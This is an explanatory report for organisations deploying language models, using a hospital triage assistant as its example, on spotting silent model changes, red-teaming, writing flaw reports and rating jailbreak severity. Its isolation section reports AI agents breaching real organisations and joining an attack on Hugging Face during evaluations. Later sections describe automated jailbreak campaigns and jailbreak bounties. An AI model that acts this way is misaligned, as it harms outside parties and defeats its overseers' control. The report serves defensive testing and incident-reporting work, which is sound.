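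None of the 37 suspected changes has been independently confirmed. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. All but three of the 37 involved models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable kind. The method flagged none of OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

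Fewer than a quarter of the endpoints that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return these probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describes a way to detect changes without them. At its least random setting, a model nearly always gives the same first token in reply to the same input. For a few inputs, however, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the two stops appearing. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

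A tool of this kind can't show the hospital whether its summaries have become worse, or whether the change was in the weights or the hardware. When it detects a change, though, the hospital has a reason to run the full set, which costs more but does show whether the summaries have become worse.

A repeated test can still miss faults in parts of the product it doesn't cover. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained about its quality for six weeks in spring 2026, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three causes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour, and a new line in the system prompt instructed the model to be brief. Anthropic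 had announced the first change inside the product. The API was unaffected, so a nightly test of it would have missed all three.

Anthropic's internal evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first either. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the line about brevity, and only a broader set of evaluations, run during the investigation, showed a 3% drop. Anthropic says that users who sent reports or posted reproducible examples helped it find the faults. The hospital therefore has reason to run some tests through the portal exactly as nurses use it, including in a session left open over lunch, and to treat nurses' complaints as data.

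### Live messages and thresholds

A test set contains only what its authors thought of, so someone also has to read a sample of real messages alongside the assistant's summaries. Messages that the assistant labelled urgent are the least useful to read, because a message whose symptom was lost is usually labelled "routine". If the assistant loses 3.4% of 180 urgent symptoms a day, about six are among some 2,800 other messages. A nurse who reads 100 of those at random each day will find about one every five days. Searching the original messages for words such as "chest" or "breath" will find them faster, but the random sample is still worth keeping because a list of search words misses misspellings and languages that its author doesn't know.

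The hospital should decide in advance how it will respond to each result, while nobody is yet defending a release date. It might choose thresholds like these.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| More than five of the 50 nightly labels change | Alert: run the full set the same day |
| The full set is worse than at the last accepted version, or one summary loses a sign of a heart attack or stroke | Roll back, and have nurses open every message until the cause is clear |
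| A nurse finds a lost urgent symptom in live traffic | Contact the patient, then add an invented version of the message to the test set |
| The fault survives a plain prompt and a second host | Report it to the developer |

The evidence needn't be equally strong in every row. Going back to last week's prompt is easy for the hospital and a missed heart attack may kill someone, so it makes sense to roll back on evidence that isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. A report to the developer should have stronger evidence behind it, because it takes up other people's time and the developer will take the hospital's next report more seriously if this one holds up.

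The hospital can roll back only the parts it controls. If the developer or the host has changed something behind a pinned name, there may be no earlier version to return to. A second model that has already passed the full set of tests is then worth having, even if it is slightly worse in ordinary use.

### What developers disclose about changes

The hospital would have less to work out for itself if companies announced what they changed. In an August 2026 study, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers on 29 questions about topics including version names, changelogs, retirement of old models and safety evaluations. The mean score was 44.4% of the maximum, and totals ranged from 8 out of 37 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. They also assessed seven hosts on four separate criteria, and six of the hosts met three of the criteria. Eight of the nine developers keep a changelog, but they record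 new models and prices more reliably than changes in how existing models behave, and only two flag changes relevant to safety.

Seven of the nine developers publish numerical safety measurements, but an outsider could not match the model that any of the nine serves to the evaluation meant to describe it. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 discusses "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API sells dated snapshots, and the report doesn't state which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic comes closest, since its recent reports name a fixed snapshot. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, and a customer still can't check that the model answering its requests is the one in the report. The obstacle doesn't seem to be technical, since Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code computed from its contents,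 which lets a customer verify later that it is getting the identical deployment.

Only one person scored the companies in the study. A co-author then audited the evidence behind the scores but did not score the companies independently. Both used only public documents and ordinary API access, so a low score means that a company discloses little and isn't evidence that it changes its models in secret or keeps poor internal records. Parts of Meta's service were open only to a waiting list, which made some questions hard to answer.

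Contracts can hinder outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall judge that the terms of six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or may discourage it. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. Those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI prohibit certain uses by competitors, in language that could plausibly extend to benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall treat the two kinds of clause alike, which may overstate the problem for a deployer. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under a competitor clause in July 2025, and press reports gave benchmarking as one of the concerns, but OpenAI is a direct competitor, unlike a hospital. Developers are unlikely to object if a hospital runs regression tests on its own assistant. If it wants to compare two developers' models and publish the results, it should read both contracts first and perhaps ask for permission in writing.

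The study proposes three triggers to replace vague legal phrases such as "material change". A marked shift in what a model can do, or in what it refuses, would require the company to evaluate it again. A measurable drift in its answers to a large fixed set of prompts would require the company to update its documentation. The company would also have to record any change to a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing rule or similar component in a disclosed log within a set time. The study offers its thresholds only as illustrations and concedes that companies might tune their systems to the fixed prompts while behaviour drifts elsewhere. It also proposes legal protection for good-faith benchmarking done for governance, auditing or academic research, which might not cover a hospital testing a product it has bought.

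The component log would be the most useful of the three triggers for the hospital. If the developer logged a new classifier on a Tuesday, the team could run its full set that evening, without waiting for eight labels to flip.

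## How does a deployer run a red-teaming exercise?

A fixed test set catches only faults that somebody has already thought of. To find others, the hospital has to ask people to try to make its assistant fail. How much it learns depends largely on decisions it makes before testing starts.

### Starting from the harm

Microsoft's AI Red Team, formed in 2018, had run more than 80 exercises on over 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes each exercise in terms of the system, the person the testers imitate, the methods, the weakness and the impact. It recommends planning backwards from the impact, by first deciding what harm could occur and then looking for ways it might come about. The same language model might help one customer write fiction and another summarise patient records, where a fault could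 do far more harm.

Microsoft developed some of the models it tested, including the Phi-3 family. Other products it tested were applications built around a model, and the study doesn't break down who trained those models. Its findings therefore can't count as evidence from deployers, though much of its advice on method suits them.

Working backwards from harm, the hospital might arrive at a plan like this.

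| Harm | Who writes the message | Fault that would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| A patient with a heart attack waits two days | A frightened patient who mentions the pain last | The summary omits the symptom |
| A suicidal patient gets no reply | A patient in distress | A safety classifier blocks the message and the summary comes back empty |
| Sicker patients wait longer | A patient who has learned which wording gets a quick answer | The label follows the tone of the message |
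| A stranger's details appear in a summary | Someone curious about a neighbour | Retrieval fetches the wrong record |

The people in the first two rows mean no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. A hospital that left the exercise to its security staff might test only the last two rows.

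### Permission and isolation

The hospital's management has to approve the exercise in writing. The hospital should also get permission from the companies whose systems the testers will touch, which may include the developer, the cloud host and the maker of the portal. A developer's abuse monitoring can't easily distinguish a nurse imitating an attacker from a real attacker, so the hospital could lose its account if it runs the exercise unannounced. The written permission should list the systems, the accounts, the dates and the forbidden subjects, and name someone who can stop the test at any hour.

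The testers then have to stay within the systems on that list. In 2026, evaluations by two developers went beyond the systems they were meant to test. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

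Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out that its own agents had probably been responsible until 20 July, four days after the disclosure.

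These were tests of hacking ability, and a hospital's exercise would be much milder. But the people running them believed, with little reason, that they had isolated their systems, and a deployer can make the same mistake. The hospital's team therefore tests the isolation before the exercise by trying to reach a harmless server of its own from inside the test environment and confirming that the connection fails. It repeats the check after every configuration change, and during the exercise somebody uses a separate machine to monitor outgoing traffic.

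If the hospital's assistant can call tools, for example to book appointments or send replies, a test on the live portal might send a message to a real patient or put an invented report of chest pain into a working nurse's queue. The team therefore uses a copy of the portal with invented patients, and replaces each tool with a dummy that records the request without carrying it out. The copy's filters or settings can differ from the live system's, so the team notes the differences and repeats the important failures through the real portal, using a test account and letting the nurses know.

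### The testers and the pass criteria

The hospital's security staff know how to attack software, but they may not recognise a dangerous summary. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes an event that seated at least one clinician and one computer scientist at every table. The clinicians brought medically realistic and ethically difficult cases, and the technical participants knew how to test the model's limits. The organisers supplied ready-made clinical notes so participants could start asking complicated questions at once. They were researchers from outside OpenAI, which owned the model, and they published the prompts and their annotations as a dataset.

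The hospital can form similar pairs and add some patients, particularly those who write in a second language or use the portal often. It should pay these patients. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that testers may see a lot of disturbing material and need to be able to stop, which matters here because one row of the plan involves writing as suicidal patients.

Even Microsoft has looked outside for expertise. On 27 July 2026 it announced the External Red Team Alliance. Through the alliance, according to *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Microsoft, 2026), the company has made unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and kinds of attack, who can take part in its exercises directly. The known gifts are modest. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's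 new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) puts one at $25,000, and NYU received the same amount (NYU, 2026). Microsoft's announcement reports no findings and doesn't specify whose models the specialists will test. The alliance is for independent researchers and invited experts, so it doesn't give a hospital that uses a Microsoft product a reporting channel.

As with the regression tests, everyone has to agree in advance on what counts as a failure. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) offers a bank of questions for planning an exercise, including which version of the model the team will test, which safeguards are already in place, how much risk is acceptable, and who will be in charge of fixing what the testers find. The hospital might disregard clumsy sentences but count as a failure any summary that omits a symptom on an agreed list, or any label less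 urgent than the one a nurse gives after reading the full message.

### A pilot in military medicine

The US Defense Department ran a much larger exercise in the autumn of 2024. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office wanted to know how language models might fail at summarising clinical notes and at giving medical advice as chatbots. It was still considering these uses, which made it a prospective deployer. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, conducted the exercise with the Defense Health Agency and the office that manages the department's healthcare software.

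More than 200 volunteers took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. They compared three popular language models on simulations of real tasks with fictional patients, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025). The department withheld the names of the models and their makers, which a spokesperson said prevented bias during the evaluation. That is a good reason to hide the names from participants, but it doesn't explain why the department kept them from the public afterwards.

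The 200 participants produced more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, or about four each. The Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) gives the same total. The spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some of the biases concerned demographics, but gave little further detail. The department did not publish how many attempts the findings took, how many were duplicates, how many could be reproduced, or how the three models compared. The total shows that clinicians could readily find things that worried them, but not how often a summary would be wrong in a military clinic.

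The department planned to use the findings to inform its policy on AI in medicine, and the office would use them to write a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises. The findings would also become benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers, according to the department's press release, which OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reproduces. Neither the playbook nor the datasets appear to be public.

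The benchmarks could give developers a strong reason to improve, since few customers are as large as the Defense Department. But the department has not said publicly that it sent the findings to the three developers, or that any of them changed a model as a result. A developer whose model later fails the benchmark will learn the score, which is less useful than the examples behind it.

### Attacks by hand and by machine

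Testers usually begin by hand. In the experience of Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, simple methods often work as well as attacks that use a model's internal calculations to optimise an input, and sometimes better. This helps deployers, because the optimised attacks typically require full access to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also advise testing the whole system. In one exercise, on an application that processed video, they found a serious weakness in an outdated piece of ordinary software, which retraining the model would not have fixed. The product's team updated the component and isolated it from the network.

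Feffer and colleagues report that testers with limited time kept returning to areas where harmful output was easy to produce, and may have left harder areas completely untested. The hospital can reduce this by assigning each row of its plan to a different pair of testers and giving each pair a fixed share of the time.

Automated red-teaming can try more attacks than manual testing. A program, often another language model, writes many variations of an attack, sends them to the system and passes the replies to a grader. Some newer tools need only a goal in ordinary language. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, the security firm Dreadnode used such a tool against Meta's Llama Scout model. One operator ran 674 attacks aimed at 68 harmful goals in about three hours, with a reported success rate of 85%. Dreadnode was an outside researcher and did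 not coordinate with Meta before publishing the results.

That 85% is hard to interpret without knowing at least three other things, including the attack budget. Suppose an attack on the hospital's assistant has a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt. A tester who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one who tries 500 times has a better than 99% chance. If testers report only whether the attack worked, the same assistant can look almost perfectly safe after one attempt or almost defenceless after 500. Dreadnode's agent made about ten attacks per goal. If a goal counted as reached when any one of ten independent attacks succeeded, a 17% success rate per attack would be enough to reach 85% of the goals.

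The result also depends on the model tested. Llama Scout was a mid-sized model from April 2025, so a hospital can learn little from the result about a newer model behind a developer's current safeguards. Even for one model, a success rate applies only to the version, prompt and filters tested.

The grader's mistakes also distort a success rate, just as they distort a failure rate. In the Dreadnode study, Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 was both attacker and grader, so any misunderstanding of a goal could affect both the attacks and the grades. Dreadnode chose it partly because models with stricter safeguards sometimes refused to write the attacks.

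Automated testing is also harder for a hospital because general-purpose tools test for general-purpose harms. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models grade simple harms such as hate speech well enough but are less reliable in medicine, where Microsoft relied on experts. An off-the-shelf grader would probably pass a fluent summary that omitted chest pain. The tools are still useful for producing variations of a test. Once a nurse has found a patient message whose summary omits a symptom, a program can rewrite the message in a hundred ways, and the nurses can write the rule for grading the results.

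Some deployers run these attacks continuously. ASAPP, which sells AI systems for customer service, tests its own systems for more than 50 types of vulnerability and tracks the attack success rate at each model update, according to Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems*. The article relays the company's claims without giving results or identifying who trained the models. The rates are comparable between updates only if ASAPP keeps the budget and the grader constant.

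### From one success to a regression test

A single failure may be random. If the assistant randomly omits a symptom in 1% of messages, testers who try 400 messages will see about four failures, although nothing is special about those four messages. The team therefore reruns each one unchanged, perhaps 20 times. If the summary omits the symptom in nine of the 20 reruns, the failure rate for that message is about 45%. The original failure doesn't count towards the rate, because it is the reason the team chose the message.

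This rate applies to only one message, so the team repeats the test with different wording, symptoms and languages to learn whether the problem is wider. In an exercise on gender bias in an image generator, Microsoft's testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand, because one picture of a male boss would have been weak evidence of bias.

Next, the hospital scores the severity of each failure. A clinician considers what would happen to the patient, how often the failure occurs and whether a nurse would notice in time. A plausible summary that omits a symptom may deserve a higher score than an absurd one, because the absurd summary would prompt the nurse to open the message. Rates and scores also make a long list of findings easier to manage. Help Net Security describes a dashboard with 232 critical findings, which somebody still has to sort into real risks,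 acceptable risks and mistakes by the grader.

The team then adds confirmed failures to the hospital's second test set as regression tests and holds out a few variants. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks and leaves the fixes to the product teams. Microsoft repeatedly attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models, in part because a repair can introduce a new fault. It could do this because it owned the models. The hospital can do the same only for its prompt and portal.

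### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Many deployers run their tests with Promptfoo, an open-source tool for evaluating and attacking AI applications. Its founders claim that teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use it. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy the company behind it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed. The sale seems to have closed, since Promptfoo's project page now describes the tool as part of OpenAI, though it gives no closing date. On 3 June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down its Evals product and recommended Promptfoo as a replacement.

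The purchase could make it easier for deployers' test results to reach the people who can change the model. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* (2026), promise to build their technology into OpenAI's "model and infrastructure layers". If a hospital and the developer of its model use the same tool, the developer can rerun a failed test from the hospital's file instead of reconstructing it from a description. But neither company's announcement commits OpenAI to collecting deployers' findings or training on them. The reporting features OpenAI describes are for customers' own records and compliance.

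Promptfoo is less independent now that OpenAI maintains it. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* (2026), developers adopted Promptfoo on the understanding that it didn't belong to any one vendor, and its website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users. A hospital that uses Promptfoo to compare an OpenAI model with a competitor's now relies on OpenAI to maintain the test. OpenAI could favour its own models without being dishonest, for example by adding new attacks more slowly where its models do badly, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

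The founders say Promptfoo will continue to support other companies' models. It also remains open source, so outsiders can inspect the code or maintain their own copy, though this protects users better against hidden changes than against the tool being neglected. The hospital can also record which version of the tool it used, write its own pass criteria and repeat important comparisons with a second tool. Two obvious alternatives, Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's Garak, also come from companies that sell AI, so the hospital's own tests are probably the best safeguard.

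### The charge of security theatre

Critics question how much assurance a red-teaming exercise can give. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises and a large body of research, and found that organisations used the term for very different activities. Some exercises had a single round and others had several. Some investigated a specific danger, such as a risk to national security, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. The testers were chosen experts, crowds or other language models. Only three of the six exercises led to published, specific examples of the risky behaviour. A 2023 US presidential order mentioned red-teaming eight times, but its definition left open which risks an exercise can find, who besides developers should take part and what should happen to the results. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security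 theater", visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them.

They worked from public documents and accept that companies may do effective work in private. Their cases come mainly from developers. Four were tests that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic ran on their own models, and a fifth was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Microsoft's test of Bing Chat, which ran on an OpenAI model, was the closest to a deployer's exercise.

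One reply to the critics is that red-teaming was never meant to assure anyone that a product is safe. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish it from benchmarking, which compares models on a common dataset, because red-teaming looks for harms that no dataset yet covers. They consider it unrealistic to guarantee safety by technical means alone and aim instead to make attacks more expensive. This is a fair defence, but it concedes the critics' main point, because a company that accepts it can no longer cite an exercise as proof of safety. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical reason to continue: without rigorous and repeated adversarial testing, organisations will struggle to judge the size of their risks. That is an argument for doing red-teaming well, which Feffer and colleagues would be unlikely to oppose.

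Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, think the problem is that red-teaming has become too narrow. They interviewed 26 people, observed three public events and found that most exercises consist of typing prompts into a finished system. Military and computer-security red teams also examine the organisation around a system, because people and routines contribute to its failures. At the hospital, such a team would ask how many seconds a nurse has for each summary and whether she ever opens a message marked "routine". If she never does, a rare omission by the model is much more dangerous, and testing the model with prompts would not reveal that danger.

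The criticism that red-teaming is theatre is strongest when a company says only that it has "red-teamed" its model. It is much weaker when the company answers the questions in Feffer and colleagues' own question bank. By that standard, the public account of the military pilot covered the participants and intended uses but left out the model versions, the number of attempts and the confirmed failures. A hospital could do better with far fewer people by reporting that 12 testers spent two afternoons on a named version, tried 400 messages, found 30 apparent failures and confirmed 11 of them in reruns, and that nobody tested Portuguese.

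## What goes into a report, and who judges its severity?

The developer's staff haven't seen the failures the hospital confirmed, so they will try to reproduce them from what the hospital sends and will have to guess at anything it leaves out. The model's name alone may not identify the exact system, since "Claude", for example, covers several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, an API or another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, the version, the means of access and the reporter's location, which can affect which laws apply. Most of the reporting systems in that study collected only the model's name, or left the other details to a free-text box.

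### A report the developer can act on

The developer also needs the settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the system context, meaning the prompt, retrieval, tools and filters around the model. It needs the exact input and output, because a description isn't enough to rerun the test. It also needs the number of attempts and failures, and what the hospital expected.

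This is how the hospital might report the twelve losses that remained when it used the plain prompt. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | Summaries of long patient messages sometimes omit an urgent symptom |
| Model and access | Model M, snapshot of 14 May 2026, through the API of cloud host H, European region |
| Date of test | 8 September 2026, 09:00 to 11:30 UTC |
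| Settings | Temperature 0.2; maximum output 200 tokens |
| System context | Prompt: "Summarise this message and include every symptom". Retrieval and tools off; host's default filter on |
| Example input | Invented message 417, attached: a request for a repeat prescription, then chest pain in the fifth paragraph |
| Example output | "Patient requests a repeat prescription." |
| Expected behaviour | The summary mentions every symptom in the message |
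| Failures and attempts | 12 of 500 invented messages, one run each (2.4%; 95% interval about 1.4% to 4.1%). Message 417 failed 7 of 20 reruns. Every test message contains an urgent symptom, so this is not the rate in ordinary traffic |
| Harm, and who bears it | Patients may wait days for urgent care. One known delay in live use; details withheld |
| Hospital's severity rating | High: possibly fatal, and a nurse who reads only the summary would not notice |
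| Other models and hosts | Another developer's model lost 2 of the same 500. A second host gave similar results with the hospital's own prompt; plain prompt not tried there |
| Sharing | The developer may pass this to the host and to other developers, without naming the hospital. Not yet public |

The hospital attaches the results for all 500 messages, so the developer can see that it didn't pick only the bad ones. It also says which test it didn't run. The developer can run that test in an afternoon, and will trust the other rows more because the hospital disclosed the omission.

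### Leaving the patient out

The hospital can't send the message that first revealed the fault, because a real patient wrote it. Deleting the name wouldn't be enough. If a retired lighthouse keeper asks for a drug that few people take, anyone who knows the town can work out who he is. So someone on the team writes a new message that keeps only the features that might cause the fault, such as the opening request, the length and the position of the symptom.

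The team then has to check that the invented message produces the same failure as the real one. It runs both through the hospital's ordinary service, which already handles patients' messages under contract. Suppose it gets these results.

| Message | Summaries that lose the symptom, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The real message | 9 |
| Invented, with request and symptom in one short paragraph | 0 |
| Invented, with the symptom in the fifth paragraph | 2 |
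| Invented, with the symptom in the fifth paragraph, after an apology | 8 |

The short version is useless as evidence because it passed all 20 runs. If it had the real message's 45% failure rate, that would happen only about six times in a million, so the writer must have removed whatever causes the fault. The last version fails about as often as the real message and contains nothing about the patient. The comparison also suggests to the developer that the apology matters, although 20 runs are too few to be sure.

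If the fault appears only when the assistant retrieves a patient's records, the team has to invent records too, with an age, a list of medicines and some old letters, arranged like the real file. It shouldn't ask an outside language model to paraphrase the original message, because that would disclose the message to another company, and the new version might still mention the lighthouse.

Patient data can also leak through the smaller fields of a report. Several developers told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted better ways for reporters to identify a session, so that staff can find the exchange in the company's logs. An identifier from the live portal would lead staff to the real patient. The hospital should supply one from the test run instead, and should also check screenshots for patient data.

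### FLARE-AI

The hospital still has to fit all this into whatever form the recipient provides. Longpre and colleagues audited 12 reporting systems. Four were run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the rest were designed by incident databases, security bodies and others. The shortest form, which OpenAI runs through the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, had 7 fields, and the longest, from MITRE ATLAS, which catalogues attacks on AI systems, had 53. The audit identified five problems.

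1. Reporters struggle to find the right channel or learn what will happen to their report. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.
2. Companies define their scope differently and use incompatible categories. Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack, but its reward programme accepts only three.
3. The forms collect different information and often omit what the developer needs to reproduce a fault.
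4. Recipients rarely coordinate well with one another. They consider it critical to know whether a flaw is already public, but only Google and CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, ask.
5. Reporters get little guidance about evidence that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children. By the study's count, one system in 12 provided it.

FLARE-AI, the open-source form that came out of this work, begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw on purpose, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and accepts no submission. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types and determine which questions appear next. The hospital would answer yes to the first question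 and no to the second, so its report would presumably be a "real-world incident".

Six fields are compulsory, and reporters can complete up to 30. This was a compromise between reporters, who wanted a short form, and recipients, who wanted a detailed one. Reporters rate severity for individuals and for society separately, because a fault that does little harm to one person may do a lot of harm across millions. Some academics doubted whether reporters could fill in the field for causes, since outsiders seldom know whether the training data or the system prompt caused the fault. A hospital that has changed one component at a time can at least rule out some causes.

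The design suits deployers less well in other ways. It makes figures on how often the fault occurs optional. The study consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly developers, researchers, security specialists and policy bodies, and none of them a hospital or bank. It also leaves flaws passed down a supply chain for later work, though deployers will have many of these through further training or dependence on another company's API.

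FLARE-AI turns the finished report into a machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers. If the report names a model, for instance, the suggestions include its developer. The reporter chooses who receives the report, or can download the file without sending it to anyone. The system keeps no copy by default.

The paper describes FLARE-AI as delivering reports automatically to dozens of developers, agencies and databases, but at its public launch on 1 July 2026 it was still a demonstration. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and the FLARE-AI team was still building the other connections. In all other cases, the reporter received a file and a list of suggested recipients. A hospital that uses the demonstration should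 therefore send the file directly to the AI developer. Security researchers have tried early versions on flaws they had already found, but future research still has to establish whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### What counted as a flaw at DEF CON

A better form doesn't help much if the two sides disagree about what a flaw is. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial of flaw reporting that had this problem, held at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2024. Over two days, 495 participants examined OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports. They earned $7,400 from a prize pool of $10,000. The participants were hackers and researchers, so the trial is evidence about reporting, not about what deployers find.

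At the event, a flaw meant any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The organisers therefore had to state what OLMo was for, and they deliberately claimed too much, including that it supported all common uses of a language model. Participants had to show that a flaw was important, supported by their evidence and inconsistent with the documentation.

The judges represented OLMo's own safety programme and came from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety-science organisation. Longpre and colleagues call the panel independent, which is hard to reconcile with the organisers' account. Volunteers helped participants argue their case. The panel began with quick checks and returned most reports at that stage, usually because the participant had shown one example of a failure that was already well known.

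This frustrated a security engineer who had submitted a series of single prompts that got past OLMo's safeguards. The panel wanted evidence that the safeguards failed systematically. It compromised by paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then began mass-producing $50 jailbreaks, and the panel stopped paying for those at the end of the first day. The engineer complained again, then produced systematic demonstrations and left with $2,350.

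Both sides had a reasonable case. An attacker may need only one prompt that works, but the engineer's early submissions gave a developer little to work with. The same was true of the hospital's first near miss, which was reason enough to warn the nurses but not much help to a developer.

The event's software recorded every prompt and output, which made it hard for participants to submit the failures and hide the successes. Spot checks still found reports whose arguments didn't match their data. While reviewing the reports, the panel also found a mistake on its own side. It had expected a guaranteed refusal whenever WildGuard, the safety classifier that accompanied OLMo, flagged a request, but the system only asked OLMo again with instructions to refuse. Participants hadn't been told how the two components fitted together, so none of them could have reported this in the field for system context.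 The hospital is in the same position with its host's filter.

A second dispute was closer to a deployer's concerns. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel accepted the report and changed the documentation to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes harm less likely among responsible users, and perhaps it does. But the panel removed the contradiction by rewriting the claim, without changing the model. If the hospital reports that its summaries omit symptoms, a developer could similarly reply that it doesn't support summarising patients' messages. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a company unable to judge reports about a specialised use should consider prohibiting that use. This would at least be honest, but the hospital would have to find another model.

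### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Once a developer accepts that something is a flaw, it has to decide how urgently to act. In July 2026, Anthropic published Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a draft scale for jailbreaks that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The draft followed a reported jailbreak that had led the US government to restrict Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on the scale with Anthropic, according to Quartz (2026).

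The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum determines a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

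The grader may raise the provisional level but not lower it. The grader may raise it, for example, if a single output is so dangerous that it alone warrants a response, if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is worse in combination with another open finding.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool or model could, the attacker would have gained something new, and the grader would have gone on to score the other axes and add up the total. If a jailbroken model produced the same output today, the capability gain would be zero because every scanner already detects Log4Shell, and the jailbreak would fall to CJS-0. The rule against lowering a score doesn't prevent this, because it restricts what a grader can do after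 the calculation, and here the capability gain used in the calculation has changed.

This is a sensible way to decide what to repair first, but "tools already available" include other companies' models. If five developers' models can all be jailbroken into finding the same vulnerability, each developer can point to the other four and score its own jailbreak at zero. No developer would then record a serious finding, even though an attacker could use any of the five models.

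The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since released a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. Graders score four comparable dimensions from zero to three, and capability gain again counts most, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises people not to rely on it before then.

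### Wrong advice and bias

The hospital summary that omitted chest pain would be rated CJS-0, because the omission gives an attacker nothing and the grader would stop at the first axis. The assistant at KBTG, the Thai bank's technology arm, would get the same rating for naming shares to buy and for its bias against people from rural Thailand. Both scales are meant for jailbreaks with consequences for cybersecurity, so this isn't a defect in either. The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak rated zero can still be harmful and that companies should deal with it through their usual procedures. But a developer with a detailed scale for jailbreaks and nothing comparable for wrong advice may well attend to the jailbreaks first.

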